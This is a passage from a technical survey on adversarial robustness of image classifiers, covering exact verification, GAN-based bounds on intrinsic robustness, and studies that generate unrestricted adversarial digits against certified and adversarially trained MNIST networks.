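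Relaxations also need more computation as inputs and networks grow. To bound the input of every ReLU, Wong and Kolter had to send one signal through the network for each input number and another for each unstable unit. An MNIST digit has 784 input numbers, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. They called the calculation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet without further shortcuts. The bounds get looser from layer to layer as well, because a loose bound on one unit loosens the bounds on all the units it feeds. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small digit networks that had not been trained to suit the relaxation, the best relaxation could certify less than half of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

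Even then, the exact solver could handle some large networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, it ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. Certified training had made that network easy to verify, but with a clean error of 72.93%, it was of little use as a classifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same kind of training produced networks that were both accurate and provably robust.

Researchers still use Reluplex on digits. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small convolutional classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.98%. Exact search nearly requires a small network, and here Reluplex handles only the fully connected part. It looks for a small change to the features entering that part that would alter the label. Two more steps then work backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to find an image, with all pixels between 0 and 1, that would produce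 the changed features. For one handwritten 6, the solver proved that no change of up to 0.2 per feature altered the label, while a change of 0.3 could turn it into a 5. These limits apply to features, not pixels, so they are not comparable with the ε of the other studies.

Xu and colleagues also retrained the classifier on 300 of the resulting images, 100 each of the digits 1, 3 and 6. Accuracy on another 300 of these images rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.09 points. However, the test images were made to fool the original network, so the 99.65% does not measure how well the retrained network would classify images found by a new search against it.

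## What can be measured when a conditional GAN supplies the data?

Exact verification gives the worst-case error of one trained network, but it does not show whether a different network could do better. Answering that for every possible classifier requires the probability distribution of the images, which nobody knows for real handwriting. With a conditional GAN, the researcher chooses the distribution of the latent vectors, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve in each coordinate), and the GAN's weights determine the image that each vector produces. One can therefore prove a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier on the generated images.

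This limit is the intrinsic robustness of the data, a term that Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). It starts from the adversarial risk of a classifier f, which is the probability that a random image x has an error within reach of the attacker:

P( some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f*(x′) )

Here f* gives the true label of any image. Intrinsic robustness is 1 minus the lowest adversarial risk among all classifiers whose error rate on clean images is at least α. The definition sets a minimum error rate because a perfect classifier would have no misclassified images for an attacker to find.

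### Theorems on inevitable adversarial examples

Three papers from 2018 suggested that the limit might be very low. They all rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any region that is not tiny. If a classifier errs on such a region, nearly every point it classifies correctly is close to one it misclassifies.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for an artificial task, in which a classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

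Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ gives the x for a given probability. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the distance is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points, but a PGD search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

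The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argued that its method gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of points.

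Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a similar law holds for MNIST. They divided pixel space with a hyperplane that left 1% of the digits on the far side, and the average L2 distance from a digit to the far side was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors at a similar rate could therefore be about five times as far away, so the error rate alone does not explain why the network is vulnerable.

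Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved from spheres to images with pixels between 0 and 1, and their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. It assumes instead that no image in a class has a probability density above some limit U, on a scale where uniform noise has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to the class, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

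1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, correcting a misprint in the exponent. For uniform noise, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. Digits are far more tightly packed. Suppose a class of digits filled a box half as wide as the full range in each of the 784 pixels, which is surely too generous. U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would give a probability below zero until ε passed 13, which is close to the change of at most 14 that turns any digit into uniform grey.

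Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed, using photographs of seeds and food and a set of AI-generated pictures. They put a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and found that the box's volume was about e^(−λn) for images of n pixel values. To fill out the boxes, they had to make most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals per class. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ at 0.80, the formula gives no information until the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.25, again enough to produce uniform grey, while the attacks in their experiments typically needed 0.0001 or less.

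Such tight packing makes robust classifiers possible in principle. Pal and colleagues had proved that robustness requires at least one class to occupy an exponentially small volume, and that it is achievable if the classes are also well separated. But attacks still got easier as resolution rose. For a seed classifier built on the pretrained image encoder CLIP, the mean squared change that fooled the classifier on 90% of the images fell tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels a side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause this. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. Those networks have learned nothing from data, so the cause may lie in the networks themselves.

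Shafahi and colleagues had already argued that image size is not the underlying cause. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit for a budget of ε on the original digits equals the limit for bε on the enlarged ones. Since the L2 length of every digit also grows by a factor of b, enlargement makes robustness no harder in principle. They still found ordinary networks much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and attributed this to weak training. They called the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

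Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made their assumption about a generator. All images come from one smooth function g of a Gaussian latent vector, and moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L · t. If no class takes up more than half of the latent distribution, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

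1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. Every latent vector belongs to some class, so the classes must meet somewhere, and concentration of measure puts most latent vectors near a boundary. The same reasoning helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share s of the images, a single change of length η alters both their labels with a probability of at least the value above minus 2s.

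The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues counts every change of label, including correct ones, such as when a 7 really has become a 1. It therefore applies to human vision as much as to networks. They concluded that if people do resist small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large latent space. They noted that a conditional generator isn't smooth in this sense, because it uses a different function for each class and has no continuous path from a 7 to a 1, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

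In the experiments, the limit on robustness was well above what the networks achieved. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the limit implied that a change of 36% of an image's typical vector length would be enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the images. For the networks tested, a change of 0.4% to 1.4% was enough.

### A limit from one generator per class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to conditional generators in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They treated such a generator as a set of separate generators, g₀ to g₉ for the digits, each with its own Gaussian latent vectors.

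Take the 7s, and suppose that a classifier misclassifies 5% of them. The latent vectors that produce those images form an error region A in the latent space, with a probability of 5%. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that this region can have after it grows by a distance r in every direction:

P(A grown by r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + r)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the inequality by analogy with the plane, where a disc gains less area than any other shape of the same size when a thin margin is added around it. Under a Gaussian distribution, the region that gains least is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat cut. A half-space with a probability of 5% begins 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. Growing it by 1 standard deviation moves its edge to 0.645 and raises its probability to 26%. A latent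 vector of 100 numbers typically has a length of about 10, so a step of 1 is modest, yet it brings more than a quarter of all 7s within reach of an error.

The attacker's budget applies to pixels, not to latent numbers. The local Lipschitz constant L links the two. It is the most that the generator stretches a small latent step: for all but a share δ of latent vectors z, every z′ within a distance r satisfies

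‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖₂

A latent step of ε/L then moves the image by at most ε, provided that the step is no longer than r. Every 7 whose latent vector lies within ε/L of the error region therefore has an adversarial example within the budget, apart from the share δ for which L is not reliable. If the classifier's error is at least α in every class, and L is the largest constant of any class, then

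robust accuracy ≤ 1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

With α = 5%, ε/L = 1 and δ close to zero, no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of 74%. The limit is 97.2% for Zhang and colleagues' digits, where α = 1.5%, ε = 3, L = 11.0 and δ = 0.1%. Φ⁻¹(1.5%) is −2.170, and adding 3/11.0 gives −1.897. Φ(−1.897) is 2.9%, and subtracting δ leaves a minimum robust error of 2.8%.

They also proved a version for classifiers whose errors may be spread unevenly across classes. A classifier does best when all its errors fall in one class, because one large error region grows less than ten small ones with the same total probability. For the digits, allowing this raises the limit from 97.2% to 97.9%.

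### Generated digits and photographs

Zhang and colleagues trained an AC-GAN on MNIST and used it to generate 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. For photographs, they used BigGAN, a large conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. They chose ten classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and called the result ImageNet10.

L can't be computed exactly for a deep generator, so they estimated it by sampling. For each class, they drew 1,000 latent vectors and 2,000 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 of each vector. They recorded the largest ratio of image distance to latent distance around each vector and took the 99.9th percentile of these maxima as L. The estimates ranged from 7.8 for the digits 3 and 7 to 11.0 for the digit 5, and in ImageNet10 from 9.4 for bullfrogs to 14.9 for pickup trucks.

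An unconditional GAN trained on MNIST had an L of 27.01. Images vary less within a class than between classes, so a generator for a single digit has less distance to cover. Zhang and colleagues report that with L at 27.01, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives a limit above 100% for every ε up to 3, which does not constrain robust accuracy. That holds for the simplified formula above. For ten equally common classes, the general formula in the same paper still shows that a change of length 3 alters the label of at least 18% of the digits. This figure includes digits that really do become another digit, so it is not comparable with a limit on robust accuracy.

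Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the generated images using a certified defence, PGD adversarial training, or TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They attacked the classifiers with PGD under an L2 budget.

| Images and training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified defence | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
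| Digits, PGD training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Digits, TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Digits, limit for any classifier | | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10, PGD training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10, TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10, limit for any classifier | | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

The limits assume an error of at least 1.5% in every class of digits and 15% in every class of photographs, close to the lowest error the classifiers reached on clean images. At ε = 3, the best digit classifier was 38 percentage points below the limit and the best photograph classifier 52 points below. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the theorems on the inevitability of adversarial examples do not apply to real image distributions, and that either better training is possible or something else limits robustness.

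The limit on robust accuracy is weak. A classifier that misclassifies 1.5% of clean digits can't have a robust accuracy above 98.5% under any attack, and the geometric argument lowers that figure by only 1.3 points at ε = 3. Using each digit's own L instead of the largest would lower it by less than another half point.

### A loose limit or poor training?

Sampling can only underestimate L, because the steepest direction may lie between the sampled ones. A larger L reduces ε/L, which raises the limit. The published limit of 97.2% may therefore be too low to hold for every classifier, but the correct limit can't exceed 98.6%, the formula's value when L is infinite.

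Random directions give poor estimates of L for the same reason that random noise makes a poor attack. If a generator stretched only one direction in its 100-dimensional latent space, the best of 2,000 random directions would typically show about 35% of that stretch. An estimate of 11.0 would then mean a true L of about 32, and the limit would be 98.2%. Real generators stretch many directions at once, so the error should be smaller. Correcting it would still widen the gap between the classifiers and the limit.

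If a classifier falls far below the upper limit, its training may not be to blame, since perhaps no classifier can come near the limit. The proof assumes that the generator stretches distances by the maximum factor, L, everywhere. Where the generator stretches them less, an attacker can move further than ε/L in the latent space without exceeding the pixel budget, and can reach more errors than the formula counts. The proof also assumes the best possible error region for the classifier, a half-space in the latent space of each class, which nothing in ordinary training produces.

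To narrow the range from below, Zhang and colleagues looked at on-manifold adversarial examples, which the generator itself can produce. For an image x of class i, they define the on-manifold adversarial risk as

P( some z′ has ‖gᵢ(z′) − x‖₂ ≤ ε and f(gᵢ(z′)) ≠ f*(gᵢ(z′)) )

On-manifold adversarial risk can't be larger than ordinary adversarial risk, because the attacker can use only generated images. The lowest achievable values of the two are equal. This is because, for any classifier, there is another that makes the same errors on generated images and is right about every other image, and its ordinary adversarial risk equals the first classifier's on-manifold risk. So if a trained classifier with an error of at least α resists on-manifold attacks on 90% of images, intrinsic robustness is at least 90%.

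PGD can't carry out this search, because there is no simple way to project a latent vector so that its image stays within ε of x. Zhang and colleagues instead minimised

‖G(z, y) − x‖₂ + λ · loss

where y is the class and the loss is low when the classifier errs. They adjusted λ by bisection, as Carlini and Wagner had done with c, and counted only the adversarial examples that ended within ε. For digits, Zhang and colleagues began each search at the latent vector whose image they had found to be closest to x. For photographs that did not get close enough, so they began at the vector that had generated x.

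In every setting, accuracy was much higher under the on-manifold attack than under PGD, and closer to the limit, especially on ImageNet10. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that trained classifiers are still far from the intrinsic robustness of the data.

The evidence is weaker than a proof, for two reasons. The search may miss adversarial examples, so it gives an upper estimate of on-manifold robustness, not a guaranteed lower limit. There is also no given method for building the imagined classifier, which is right about every image that the generator can't produce. Fawzi and colleagues do give a method for building a robust classifier, but it guarantees only half the distance. Their classifier replaces any input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and labels that image. If an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance t, the nearest generated image to the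 result is at most t away from it, since x itself is that close. That image is therefore at most 2t away from x. The method thus turns a classifier that resists on-manifold changes of length 2 into one that resists all changes of length 1. In practice, the nearest generated image is hard to find.

The comparison also assumes that a change of length 3 does not alter the true label. Turning nine background pixels to full ink is a change of exactly that length, and it might close the top of some 4s, turning them into 9s. If so, a few correct answers are counted as errors under PGD, and the gap on digits is somewhat smaller than it looks.

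### Estimates from real images

All these figures describe generated images. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, object that a generated distribution may differ from the real one. Fawzi and colleagues had allowed for this in one of their theorems. If generated images can be paired with real ones at an average distance of W, the theorem's upper limit on the average distance to a change of label rises by only W. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the generator reproduces the data exactly.

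Prescott and colleagues used real images. They chose a direction in pixel space, ordered the digits along it, and cut off the last 1% with a half-space, which represented a classifier's errors. They then counted the digits within ε of the cut and searched for the direction that gave the smallest count. On artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer is 84.13%, the method gave 84.18%.

For real MNIST digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the best half-space contained 1.25% of the test digits, and 1.75% lay inside it or within 0.3 of it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* used regions built from boxes, and 7.24% of the test digits lay inside or within the same distance. Any such region could be the set of inputs that some classifier gets wrong, so intrinsic robustness at this budget is at least about 98%. The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained had a robust accuracy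 of 89.3% at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and an error of about 5%, intrinsic robustness is at least 93.7%.

Zhang and colleagues bound intrinsic robustness from above, using generated digits and the L2 norm, while Prescott and colleagues estimate it from below, using real digits and the L∞ norm. Both results are close to 1 − α. This is good evidence that the spread of the data does not force classifiers to be as vulnerable as they are. It is not evidence that anyone can train a more robust one, and Prescott and colleagues say that the classifier behind their estimate may not be learnable.

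*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects to estimates of this kind because they ignore the labels. A half-space may include clear digits that no sensible classifier would get wrong, whereas the errors of the best trained models tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain. Restricting the search to regions with high label uncertainty leaves fewer candidates, so the estimate of intrinsic robustness can only fall or stay the same. An AC-GAN is poorly suited to testing this objection because its training penalises ambiguous images.

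## Can searching a conditional GAN find digits that fool robust classifiers?

An AC-GAN that rarely generates ambiguous digits is more useful for attacks than for theory, because an attacker wants digits that people read easily and the classifier gets wrong. In 2018, Song and colleagues searched an AC-GAN's outputs for such digits and found thousands, even for classifiers with proofs of robustness to small changes.

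Let o(x) be the label that people give a realistic image x. In symbols, the unrestricted adversarial examples of a classifier f are the set

{ x : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

Ordinary test errors also count as unrestricted adversarial examples. Song and colleagues attacked a copy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network that misclassifies 1.6% of clean test digits, so the MNIST test set already contains about 160 such examples for it. Searching a conditional GAN can produce new ones on demand, for any requested digit and even for a chosen wrong label.

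Later papers use different definitions. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, include any image whose class people can recognise, realistic or not. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, also require that people not notice any modification. They compare each image with an original, so their definition excludes images generated from scratch, like those Song and colleagues make.

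### The search

Suppose an attacker wants a 7 that the classifier reads as a 1. The attack draws a random starting vector z⁰, sets z equal to it, and then moves z in small gradient steps to lower the sum

Fool + λ₁ · Stay + λ₂ · Label

whose three terms are

Fool = −log f(1 | G(z, 7))

Stay = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0)

Label = −log c(7 | G(z, 7))

Here f(1 | ·) is the probability the target classifier assigns to label 1, c(7 | ·) is the probability the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier assigns to label 7, and m is the number of latent variables.

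Fool is large when the target classifier assigns a low probability to the label 1. An untargeted attack replaces the label 1 with whichever wrong label is currently most probable.

Stay is zero while every latent number is within r of its starting value, and it grows in proportion to any distance beyond r. Without it, all searches for a 7 might end at the same image. It also keeps the image close to one that was probably a 7 to begin with. But Stay only penalizes distance and doesn't cap it. Against Mądry and colleagues' network, r was 0.1 and λ₁ was 50. With 100 latent numbers, moving one of them by 1.1 would add 50 × 1/100 = 0.5 to the sum. If that move also doubled the probability of the label 1, it would subtract 0.69, so the sum would fall and the search would favor the move.

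The Label term rises when the auxiliary classifier stops recognising a 7. Song and colleagues hoped that this classifier's mistakes would be largely unrelated to the target's, so that it could catch images that had turned into another digit. However, their list of settings gives λ₂ = 0 for every attack on MNIST, and they used the term only for photographs. On digits, whether an image kept its intended label therefore depended entirely on the generator's reliability and on staying near the starting vector.

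The search runs for 100 or 500 steps, depending on the target. If the classifier still does not return the wanted label, the algorithm draws a new starting vector and tries again until it succeeds.

Song and colleagues explain why this search works with the same argument that explains FGSM, which is that many small changes can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Here the changes are made to latent numbers instead of pixels. There are fewer latent numbers than pixels, but each one can alter the whole image.

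A second version of the attack adds a small perturbation to the generated image:

x = G(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

The variable τ holds one number per pixel, and the search adjusts it together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than ε, which was 0.3 on MNIST. The basic attack can find only on-manifold adversarial examples, but this noise-augmented version can also produce images outside the generator's range. If a list of real test digits replaced the generator, the noise-augmented attack would be close to PGD.

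### Success rates against robust classifiers

Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on all the MNIST digits, including the test set, assuming that an attacker can collect many images. The classifiers were trained only on the training set. For the three MNIST targets, Song and colleagues used weights that the defences' inventors had trained.

The GAN generates each image from scratch, so there is no original digit whose label can be reused. Instead, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled the images. Five workers saw each image and chose a digit or "N/A", and the majority vote became the label. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

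They generated 1,000 untargeted images per digit against each certified defence, and 100 images for each of the 90 pairs of requested digit and wrong answer against Mądry and colleagues' network. The algorithm returns only images that fool the classifier, and the success rate is the share of these that people labelled as the requested digit. The rate leaves out failed searches, so a classifier fooled only after a hundred restarts could get the same figure as one fooled on the first.

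| Classifier | Error on test images under small changes | Success rate, basic search | Success rate, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST | at most 35.0% (proof, ε = 0.1) | 86.6% | |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | at most 5.8% (proof, ε = 0.1) | 88.8% | |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 10.4% (best public attack, ε = 0.3) | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet, SVHN | 59.9% (PGD, ε = 0.03) | 84.2% | 91.6% |
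| Adversarially trained ResNet, CelebA | 20.5% (PGD, ε = 0.03) | 91.1% | 86.7% |

A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier labeled as female or male. Song and colleagues chose these datasets because paid workers can label their images easily. They avoided Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they considered more ambiguous.

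In the third row, 10.4% is a share of all test digits, while 85.2% is a share of images that had already fooled the network, so the difference between them is not a rise in a single rate. Song and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable, since the small-change attacks were untargeted and limited in how much they could alter each image.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, give a better estimate of how often the search fools a classifier. They ran it against four MNIST networks trained on PGD examples, and it succeeded in 84.6%, 80.7%, 87.8% and 44.5% of cases, compared with 5.9%, 36.2%, 9.6% and 81.1% for PGD. They took the requested digit as the true label without asking people, so rates below 100% presumably reflect failed searches. The search was much more effective than PGD on three of the four networks, though some of its successes may be digits of the wrong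 class.

These results don't refute the certificates, which cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to particular digits. A newly generated 7 is not within 0.1 of any of those digits. Dunn and colleagues checked this for ten digits from their own attack that they had picked for their likeness to the training data. The smallest L∞ distance from these to any training digit was 0.838. Song and colleagues agree that the defence is not broken, because the proof and the attack concern different threats.

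### Can people spot the generated digits?

An attacker could also defeat the certified networks with ordinary PGD by exceeding the certified budget. Song and colleagues raised ε until PGD succeeded about as often as their search. This required ε = 0.31 against Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 0.2 against Wong and Kolter's. They then showed people a real digit beside either a PGD-attacked digit or a generated one and asked which was artificial, so guessing would be right half the time.

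| Target | PGD digits identified | Generated digits identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still identified more than three quarters of them. Fazlija and colleagues object that earlier human tests in this field, including this one, do not give statistically significant evidence. In their own study, 346 people rated photographs from six other unrestricted attacks, and the photographs from all six clearly failed to pass as unmodified. This matters if a person checks the images by eye, because they might catch most of the attacks, but a classifier that misreads a slightly artificial-looking 7 has still made an error.

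### Weak transfer

Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network, excluding those that people had rejected. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of real digits. Two ResNets, one of them adversarially trained, labelled 92.7% and 93.7% correctly. Raghunathan and colleagues' certified network did worst, at 77.1%, but it was also the least accurate on real digits, at 95.8%.

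An undefended network classifies nearly all of these digits correctly, so the search found errors specific to one network rather than digits that are hard in themselves. This also makes the attack weaker in a black-box setting, where the attacker has to rely on transfer.

Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel made the digits fool other networks more often. Accuracy fell to 78.3% for the ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, and from 84.3% without the noise to 63.0% for Wong and Kolter's network. The latter has certificates only for perturbations of up to 0.1, so the extra errors may come more from the pixel noise than from the generator.

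Dunn and colleagues tested how often each of six MNIST networks misclassified digits that their attack had made for the other five. The rates ranged from 1.3% to 67.8% and depended mostly on which network was classifying the digits. One network, certified at ε = 0.3, misclassified between 48% and 68% of the digits made for each of the others.

### Digits of the wrong class

Results for the digit 1 were much worse than the averages in the first table. When Song and colleagues requested a 1, people accepted as 1s only 48.3% of the images that fooled Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 57.3% of those that fooled Wong and Kolter's. Every other digit scored above 80%. A 1 is usually a single stroke, and a classifier seldom misreads a clear one, so the search probably often had to draw something that was no longer a 1 to satisfy the first loss term.

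The problem is a matter of counting. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits, and 1% of them show the wrong digit, such as a 9 where the request was for a 4. Suppose also that the classifier reads those 100 digits as what they are, and errs on 0.5% of the other 9,900. The classifier then disagrees with the requested label about 150 times:

- 100 disagreements are the generator's fault, because the image shows a different digit.
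- About 50 are the classifier's fault, and these are the adversarial examples.

Anyone who trusted the requested labels would report 150 adversarial examples, and two thirds of them would be false. In general, if the generator errs at rate a and the classifier at rate b, the generator's share of the disagreements is

a / (a + (1 − a) · b)

This share grows as the classifier improves, which makes an unchecked success rate less reliable. With a = 1%, the share is about 17% for a classifier that errs on 5% of the digits and 91% for one that errs on 0.1%.

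Dunn and colleagues sampled digits from an ordinary conditional GAN, kept those that Wong and Kolter's network did not classify as the requested digit, and asked people what the digits were. People saw the requested digit in only 66% of them. A generator that drew the wrong digit just 0.9% of the time would account for this result if the network misclassified 1.8% of the correctly drawn digits, as it does with real ones.

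These figures describe random sampling, and a search can raise or lower the share of errors that come from the generator rather than the classifier. An image generated as a 4 that looks like a 9 lowers the Fool term just as well as a true 4 that the classifier misreads. Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classifier is more often the source of the error. They prove a bound on how much small input changes can alter the outputs of a linear function with independent random weights. The bound on the average change per output is lower when the function has few inputs and many outputs. A generator turns about a hundred numbers into 784, and a classifier turns 784 into 10, so the generator should be less sensitive to small input changes.

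That argument is weak for robust classifiers because adversarial and certified training adjust the weights to make the network stable, which leaves them far from independent and random. The bound is also only an upper limit. Song and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that a similar relation holds for non-linear networks. Their human labels are much better evidence. The success rate was 85% or more, so most of their images were valid, even without the auxiliary classifier's help.

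Robust training may even make wrong digits more likely. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as sampling from a product of two distributions:

p(x) ∝ exp(−c₂ · loss for the target label) × exp(−c₁ · distance from the original)

Samples drawn from the first factor alone were indistinct shapes when the classifier was an ordinary MNIST one, but clearly recognisable digits of the target class when it was adversarially trained. Raising a robust classifier's score for a 1 therefore tends to draw a real 1 into the image, and the attack's results can show traces of both digits.

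*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) reports a similar drift in a generator trained to draw 1s and 7s that a classifier would read as 2s. The digits developed blobs at the top and bottom that made them look more like 2s. Tsai reduced the effect by counting the attack loss only for images that did not yet fool the classifier, so that training stopped pushing the others further toward 2s.

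Many of the accepted images are also less clear than real digits. All five workers gave the same label to only about half of Song and colleagues' images. *Defuse* (2021), a study of using generated digits to debug classifiers, found that people agreed slightly less about digits from regions that a classifier got wrong than about other digits.

Transfer rates can have the same fault. When Wang and colleagues gave the digits from Song and colleagues' search to a second network, it misclassified 23.8% of them after ordinary training and between 20.1% and 20.8% after three kinds of adversarial training. PGD digits fooled the ordinary version 97.5% of the time and the adversarially trained ones at most 6.5%. If about a fifth of the digits from the search did not show the requested class, every good classifier would appear to misclassify them, and the rate would hardly depend on training. Without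 human labels, we can't distinguish this explanation from real transfer.

### Changing the generator's weights

A search leaves the generator as it is and looks for a suitable latent vector. The alternative is to retrain the generator so that nearly every latent vector gives an image that fools the target. Dunn and colleagues took a conditional GAN that already drew good digits and continued its training with a second goal. For an untargeted attack, the additional loss was

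logit of the requested label − highest other logit

computed by the target classifier, whose weights stayed fixed. It is negative when the classifier is wrong.

Training a generator to fool a classifier conflicts with training it to make realistic images. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch to do both, the gradients of the two losses ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. Starting from an already trained generator reduced the conflict. They also stopped rewarding the generator for making the classifier more and more confident in a wrong answer, and they used the attack loss in only a tenth of the training steps, with ordinary GAN training in the rest. Without these measures, almost every image fooled the classifier, but the images became visibly unrealistic and might no longer match their labels.

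People confirmed the requested label for 80% of the digits that Wong and Kolter's certified network classified as something else, compared with 66% before the retraining. The retraining produced more disagreements, and a larger share of them were genuine. The figure was 90% for a small network with no defence. When people had to choose which of two digits was real, they picked the generated one 24% of the time, close to the 21.8% that Song and colleagues found against the same defence.

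The main advantage of retraining the generator over a search is that the generator can adapt to changes in the classifier. Dunn and colleagues first trained a classifier on digits from Song and colleagues' attack, using 64 new digits in each of 300 steps, and it soon resisted that attack. They then tested their own attack over repeated rounds. In each round, they retrained the original generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of its digits to the training data, and trained the classifier until it gave almost all of them the label requested from the generator. After 30 rounds, the retrained generator could still fool the classifier with most of its digits. However, they measured this by the requested labels alone, so some of the later successes may be digits of the wrong class, and the classifier may have learned from wrong labels.

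A retrained generator is also faster, because it needs only one pass, while Song and colleagues' search needs 100 to 500 steps through both networks for every attempt. For 1,000 MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds for their own retrained generator, 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the search.

Wang and colleagues' AT-GAN differs from Dunn and colleagues' method in how it tries to keep each image true to its label. It trains a copy of the generator to fool the classifier and penalises the L2 distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same latent vector and label. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 90.0% to 99.7% against the four MNIST networks trained on PGD examples. They judged realism by looking at samples. Dunn and colleagues criticise them for assuming that all the labels were right, and point out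 that the penalty restricts the attack without guaranteeing that any image stays within a given distance of the original.

Tsai's generator takes the target wrong label as a third input, alongside the latent vector and the class, and learns both goals in one training run. It fooled Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network with 64.2% of its digits, again without human labelling. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (Yu, Song and Lu, 2019) tested two designs on undefended classifiers with 99.1% accuracy on digits and 92.0% on Fashion-MNIST. The first generates the adversarial image directly, which worked well for clothes with similar outlines, such as pullovers and coats, but poorly for pairs like trousers and sneakers. The second generates an ordinary image and a separate perturbation and blends them, which preserved more detail, such as shirt patterns.

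Human checks can greatly reduce success rates. Dunn and colleagues cite an earlier MNIST generator by Sharif and colleagues that had a success rate of 8.34% against a robust network. The rate fell to 0.83% when Sharif and colleagues kept only the digits that people were likely to understand.

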